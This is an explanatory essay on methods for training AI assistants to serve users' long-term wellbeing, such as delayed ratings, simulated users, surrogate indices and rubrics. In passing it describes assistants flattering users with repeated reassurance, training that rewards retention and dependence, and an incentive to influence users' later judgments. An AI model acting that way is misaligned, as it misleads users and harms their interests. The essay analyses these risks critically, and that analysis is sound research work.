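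Even a perfect trial yields only one result per model, but preference tuning needs a score for each reply. A student who asks five questions a day receives about 150 replies in a month, and a single exam mark cannot show which of them helped. *Position*, the 2026 paper that calls for models optimised for users' well-being, describes this as a credit-assignment problem in which feedback becomes sparser and noisier as the time horizon grows, so training drifts towards whatever signal is plentiful. A long trial is therefore better suited to choosing between finished models than to training one.

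### Asking users again

Gebreegziabher and colleagues built a browser extension that collects a separate, later rating for individual conversations. When a chat ends, a language model checks whether it belongs to one of nine topics, such as travel or homework, and the user rates it. If the user then opens an email in Gmail that has the same topic and shares enough words with the chat, the extension shows the chat again and asks for a new rating. The second rating came an average of 44 hours after the first.

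The eight participants' trust fell, and they also often changed their ratings of how relevant a reply had been, lowering them 36 times and raising them 18 times. All 29 changes in clarity ratings were downward, but the p-value was 0.068. It would be far smaller if the 29 changes were independent, so the test probably compared participants rather than conversations, with only a few participants having changed their ratings. A second rating can reflect errors that users discover only later. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy, relying on ChatGPT's description, and then learned from one of them that it was no longer in force.

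Two days is long enough for a user to discover that a fact was wrong, but too short for them to lose a skill. Homework made up 69% of the conversations, and for most of these the second rating probably came before any exam. An email is also only a rough sign that something has happened. Even a rating after the exam wouldn't compare the two replies, because a student who received the full solution can't say how they would have done with the hint. To turn delayed ratings into something like a preference comparison, a developer would have to randomly assign the two replies among many similar students and compare the groups' later ratings.

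*Position* recommends using follow-ups days or weeks later only to evaluate models at first, and training models on the answers only after researchers have validated them. This caution is sensible because people's later opinions can reflect their circumstances more than the advice. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, people who had acted on suggestions rated them higher weeks later, even when the suggestions were about a hobby.

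### Simulating the consequences

Developers can simulate later outcomes instead of waiting for them. In Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment, simulated customers gave ratings after seeing how their purchases turned out. Real participants made better purchases with a model trained on these ratings than with one trained on immediate ratings. The effect of a hint on a student is harder to simulate than the outcome of a purchase, because it depends on what the student does next.

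Training responds only to differences between replies' scores, so a simulator's errors matter when they vary from reply to reply. Suppose a full solution has an outcome of −1 because students copy it, and a hint has an outcome of +1. If the simulated student studies every solution line by line, the simulator might score the solution at 1.2 and the hint at 1, and training would favour the harmful reply. The simulator could just as easily overrate hints. If the simulated student perseveres with a vague hint that would make a real student give up, training would produce too many vague hints.

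Simulated users tend to be easier to work with than real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks. The simulators were excessively cooperative and showed little realistic frustration or ambiguity, so AI agents succeeded more often with them than with people. The simulators also gave more positive feedback than people did. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) cites further studies in which tests with simulated users poorly predicted how an assistant performed with real ones and obscured differences between demographic groups. An assistant trained on such simulations might work well on average but badly for a group that the simulator misrepresents.

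*Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning?* (2025) reports more encouraging results. It used language models to simulate people's reactions in the settings of four earlier studies of health behaviour, on topics such as persuading smokers to quit. Strategies learned from the simulated reactions could outperform baseline strategies. The researchers could test this because they had real data from the four studies. Data on how months of chatbot use affect people are much scarcer, so a simulator of those effects would be hard to check.

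### Predicting later outcomes from early measures

Economists face a similar problem with schools and job training, whose effects on earnings take years to appear. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several early measures, known as surrogates, into a prediction of the later outcome. The method needs two datasets. The first comes from an experiment that records people's backgrounds, the treatment they received and their early measures, but ends before the later outcome occurs. The second, often older, records backgrounds, early measures and the later outcome, but not which treatment people received.

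The second dataset supplies the surrogate index, which is the average later outcome Y among people with early measures s and background x:

μ(s, x) = average of Y when S = s and X = x

The index gives each person in the experiment a predicted outcome. When the experiment assigns versions at random, the estimated effect is

average of μ(S, X) with model A − average of μ(S, X) with model B

Suppose the early measures are an unaided quiz after one week and minutes of practice, and the later outcome is an exam mark. Students with model A score 2 points higher on the quiz and practise 10 minutes longer than students with model B. If each quiz point is associated with 0.6 more exam points in the older data, and each minute of practice with 0.05 more, the predicted gain from model A is (2 × 0.6) + (10 × 0.05) = 1.7 exam points.

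The method depends on two strong assumptions besides random assignment. Surrogacy means that the model affects the exam mark only through the early measures, so two students with the same background, quiz score and practice time have the same expected mark whichever model they used. Comparability means that the early measures predict the exam mark equally well in both datasets. Athey and colleagues prove that no one can test these assumptions with the two datasets alone, so someone has to wait for the later outcome at least once to check them.

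"The Surrogate Index" tests this method on a job-training programme that ran in four parts of California. It sets aside the nine-year results for one of them, Riverside, and uses data from the other three to build an index. The index then predicts Riverside's results from its first six quarters of records on employment, earnings and welfare payments. The predictions came close to the programme's real long-run effect on employment, with standard errors 35% smaller than those of the direct estimate. Matching that precision directly would take a sample about 2.4 times as large, so a valid index could make trials of AI models much cheaper.

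An invalid index can get the direction of an effect wrong. Students who do well in practice usually do well in exams, so an index might use practice scores as a surrogate for exam scores. In the Turkish school trial, GPT Base raised practice scores by 13.7 points. If each practice point had been associated with half an exam point in earlier classes, the index would have predicted a gain of about 7 exam points, but the actual effect was a loss of about 5. Practice scores earned with a chatbot's help don't predict exam scores the way practice scores did in earlier classes.

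Athey and colleagues recommend using several measures partly for this reason. They give the example of an advertiser who uses clicks to predict purchases. Clicks may work well for informative advertisements, but clickbait attracts clicks from people who have no interest in buying. Also measuring the time people spend on the website reduces the error. Training on an index would make such errors more likely, because training favors any reply that raises the early measures, however it does so. A participant in the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe gave an equivalent example from industry. If activity after 7 days predicts activity after 60, a company can send a notification every 7 days, which raises the early figure so that it no longer predicts the later one.

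Job training also ends, whereas a student can keep using an assistant, so an index based on the first week can't include the assistant's effects in the tenth week, except to the extent that the first-week measures predict them. Sigerson and colleagues list this as an open problem for any permanent change to a product. Another difficulty is that hidden events, such as a bereavement, can affect both the early measures and the outcome. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) develops a version of the method for data with such hidden influences.

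Early measures have worked fairly well on platforms. The workshop's participants agreed that short-run and long-run effects seldom have opposite signs. In 95% of 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision whether to launch a change would have been the same after two weeks as after two months. It was often hard to improve on simply using the early value of the long-term measure. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) found a clearer benefit from a surrogate index. After the first month, estimates based on the index were indistinguishable from estimates based on 18 months of actual revenue. A policy optimised directly for revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably outperform the status quo.

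The exceptions matter more here because they include changes to content quality, which is arguably the closest thing on these platforms to a change in how a model replies. Facebook removed several quality filters, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube ranked sensational videos lower, watch time fell by 0.5% after three weeks, then recovered and rose above the comparison group's after three months.

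None of these outcomes measures wellbeing. To build an index for loneliness or unaided skill, researchers would first need long trials that measured them. *Evaluating for the Long Term* notes that learning an index purely from experiments takes at least as many long experiments as the index has components, and that an index learned from one class of changes can mislead when applied to another. For example, an index learned from changes to reply length might poorly predict the long-term effects of changes to flattery.

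*Long-term Measurements* (2026) proposes having models infer changes in users, such as declining skill, from what they write, and using these inferences as a reward in training. This would supply the frequent feedback that reinforcement learning needs. But a student's messages come from sessions with the AI, so they may not show what the student can do without it.

### Rewarding the whole conversation

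A more modest step is to score a reply by how the rest of the conversation goes. In ordinary preference tuning, a clarifying question may lose to an immediate draft, even if the draft then takes five rounds of correction. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, define the reward for a reply as

average of R(whole conversation), over the ways the conversation might continue

R is a score for completing the task plus a judge's score for qualities such as interactivity, minus a penalty for length. Simulating the next few turns after each candidate reply, with GPT-4o-mini as the user, gives an estimate of that reply's average R. Replies with higher averages become the chosen ones for DPO or earn higher rewards in reinforcement learning.

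The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on writing documents, coding and mathematics, and compared it with the same model instructed to ask clarifying questions. In mathematics, the best trained version scored 16.5%, compared with 12.5% for the instructed model. That is about eight more problems out of 200, so chance could explain some of the gain. The researchers also asked 201 crowdworkers to write documents with an AI assistant. Those who worked with a CollabLLM model were 17.6% more satisfied and took 10.4% less time. Training a model to look a few turns ahead can evidently please users as well as serve them better, and ratings given at the end of a task can reflect the benefit.

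However, this reward covers only the session, so it doesn't depend on how the student with the mechanics problem does on the exam. The task score depends on whether the final answer is right, regardless of who worked it out. A full solution earns that score in one reply, while hints that lead the student to the same answer take more words and incur a larger length penalty. The judge might still favour the hints because they are more interactive.

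*Position* suggests two ways to extend such rewards past the session. One is to train a model to predict a conversation's eventual outcome from its first part and use the predictions as rewards during the conversation. The other, which takes more resources, is to compare whole conversations by what followed, preferring those that led to less regret or greater clarity. Both require someone to collect the later outcomes. A longer horizon also brings back the incentive to influence users' future judgments instead of helping them.

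### Written standards and rubrics

Written standards let developers apply knowledge about later outcomes without measuring them. A model or an expert judges replies against a document or a rubric. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses its constitution directly in training, to create synthetic data and to rank responses.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says Claude should care about people's long-term wellbeing as well as their immediate wishes. It allows reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may be happy to rely on Claude for it, unless they are trying to learn programming. If a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while helping them find other sources of support. This standard for reliance is close to the definition of dependence as use that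 its benefits do not explain. However, Claude usually has to guess from a few messages what a person would endorse.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains the document that sets out how its models should behave. It refers to a commitment to optimise replies for users' benefit rather than for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". The qualifier "non-beneficial" is reasonable, since a long session may be useful, but it leaves OpenAI to decide which time is beneficial.

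OpenAI has also trained its models to discourage emotional reliance, and tested for it. It defines emotional reliance as signs of unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT that could replace real-world support or interfere with daily life. Search Engine Journal reports that an October 2025 update trained the default GPT-5 model to recognise when someone treats it as a primary source of emotional support, and to encourage contact with other people and professional help. In internal tests and clinicians' reviews, the updated model gave 65% to 80% fewer replies that fell short of the desired behaviour.

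Those percentages measure the model's replies. A model can pass by recommending that someone call a friend, whether the person then acts on the advice, ignores it, or moves to another chatbot. OpenAI's figures therefore support the second step of the claim, that training can change a trait, but don't show whether users became less dependent.

Rubrics can cover smaller features of a reply. *Position* suggests scoring whether the reply helps the user tolerate ambiguity, invites them to consider someone else's perspective, and keeps emotional support separate from agreement. In its example, a user repeatedly asks about a romantic interest's mixed signals, and the assistant keeps replying that the other person is probably just busy. Each reply is harmless, but weeks of reassurance can delay an honest assessment. Even the first of these replies would score lower under a rubric that rewards helping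 the user tolerate ambiguity.

A rubric of this kind is a surrogate index whose weights come from psychological theory instead of data, and it needs the same validation. But developers need not repeat that validation for every reply. If a trial with 12,600 people showed that a feature of replies improved wellbeing, a developer could reward that feature in millions of comparisons, at least until the models or their users changed too much for the result to hold. Athey and colleagues similarly recommend building a library of indices that researchers have already checked against long-term results.

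### The case for a longer horizon

Denton and colleagues want developers to invest in such methods. They describe immediate benefits and delayed risks in four areas: thinking, relationships, emotions, and identity and agency. For instance, an AI may relieve someone's social anxiety at first but, over months, make dealing with other people feel like more effort. They also cite a year-long study of cancer specialists in which early productivity gains came with a gradual loss of the expertise people need to check the AI's work. Users who lose expertise may also become worse at judging replies, which would make immediate ratings less reliable as the harm increased.

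Denton and colleagues treat training as a point where developers can intervene, so the proposal doesn't depend on preference tuning having caused these harms. Rewarding replies that make students reason could be worthwhile even if students lost practice for reasons unrelated to ratings. The proposal still needs evidence that the new training improves outcomes, and so far no one has tuned a general assistant on people's measured wellbeing and then followed its users to see whether they did better.

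Denton and colleagues propose keeping immediate usefulness as one objective among several, and having developers state whose welfare they are optimising, over what period and by which values. They point out that research on long-term effects usually appears after a model is finished and seldom influences its training data or objectives. Changing this would require slower development as well as better measures.

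*Position* makes the narrower demand that each provider offer at least one widely accessible mode optimised for long-term wellbeing. Users would opt in and could choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. Providers would still optimise for immediate preferences in work such as coding and summarising. The paper's main argument is an analogy with therapists and mentors, whom people trust partly because they will say unwelcome things. But a good therapist knows the client over many sessions and is accountable to a profession, advantages that an assistant lacks by default.

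### Paternalism

If a student asks for a solution at midnight and the model gives only hints because hints improve exam results, the student can fairly object that the choice was theirs. They may have a good reason they haven't mentioned, such as another exam in the morning. Heavy-handed guidance can also backfire, because people tend to resist it.

*Position* answers that users should choose the mode, see a brief reason whenever the model pushes back, and be able to overrule it. It also argues that current training is no more neutral, because it already determines whose interests count and over what period, without telling anyone. It concedes that an optional mode can still be paternalistic, since defaults and labels influence what people choose.

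Deciding how easily the student should be able to overrule the coach is harder. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, an impulsive self acts against a person's considered wishes. If the student can turn off the coach with one click, they will do so on impulse at midnight, and the mode will achieve little. If turning it off takes a day, the mode binds the student against their current wishes, although at their own earlier request. People accept such arrangements elsewhere, as when they lock savings away, so the objection to binding users is much weaker when they set the rule themselves in advance than when a developer or a school sets it.

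Some would leave training alone and instruct the model to act as a coach, since instructions are faster to change. *Position* replies that such instructions would conflict with the model's training for approval and might lose their effect over time. The evidence for this is mixed, since instructions worked well for GPT Tutor but models do not always follow them. Developers could compare the two approaches by randomly assigning students to a tutor given coaching instructions or a retrained one.

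An optional mode would also be hard to evaluate from ordinary use. People who choose a coach are probably more motivated than people who don't, and would do better in exams anyway. A fair test would be to recruit people who want the coach and give it to half of them immediately and the rest later.

### Which measure of wellbeing

Philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether wellbeing consists of pleasant feelings, satisfaction with life, or developing one's abilities. *Position* notes that athletes may suffer in training and still be glad of it, so a measure of momentary mood would count the training as harm. It recommends established questionnaires, such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale, alongside outcomes specific to the decision someone brought to the AI. Denton and colleagues add that standards of wellbeing vary between cultures, and that what benefits one user may harm other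 people.

The choice of measure can decide whether a developer finds a reason to change anything. When Zhao and colleagues had people give up AI for two weeks, loneliness fell slightly, but mood and general wellbeing did not change significantly. Averaging the measures doesn't avoid the problem, because someone has to choose the weights.

Disagreement about what counts as wellbeing matters less when users name the outcome themselves. Goals such as passing a mechanics course or drinking less can be measured without a theory of wellbeing. This works for goals that people can state and check, but it misses slow changes that people don't think to name, such as phoning a parent less often.

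### Privacy and retention

Following outcomes requires collecting information about people's lives outside the chat. The extension by Gebreegziabher and colleagues reads emails and records visited sites, page titles and times. The browsing record stays on the user's computer, and only the part between a chat and the related email is shared, with the user's permission. Most participants were comfortable with this, but three of the eight wanted finer control, such as approving individual addresses. People who volunteer to install such software are unlikely to represent those who worry most about privacy.

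*Position* accepts the privacy concern and proposes voluntary follow-ups that collect as little data as possible. A single question a month later reveals much less about a user than a browsing history does, and a one-off study with paid volunteers can validate a rubric without tracking ordinary users. But collecting less data gives weaker evidence about which reply had which effect, and users who decline to answer would have no influence on the result.

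The easiest long-term data to obtain are companies' existing records of whether users come back. This creates the most serious practical danger in the call for longer horizons, because a developer could respond by optimising retention and describing the result as long-term value. Removing clickbait from platforms eventually made people more active, which offers some reassurance that retention can favour quality over superficial appeal, but rewarding retention would still reward dependence.

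Denton and colleagues conclude from the history of recommender systems that developers must not reduce their targets to engagement or continued use. Companies could use retention data safely if they paired them with a measure that would get worse if users became dependent. For a tutor, that could be a test that students take without its help. If students return more often and do better on the test, the tutor is probably helping. If they return more often but do worse, a company that looked only at retention would mistake the harm for success.
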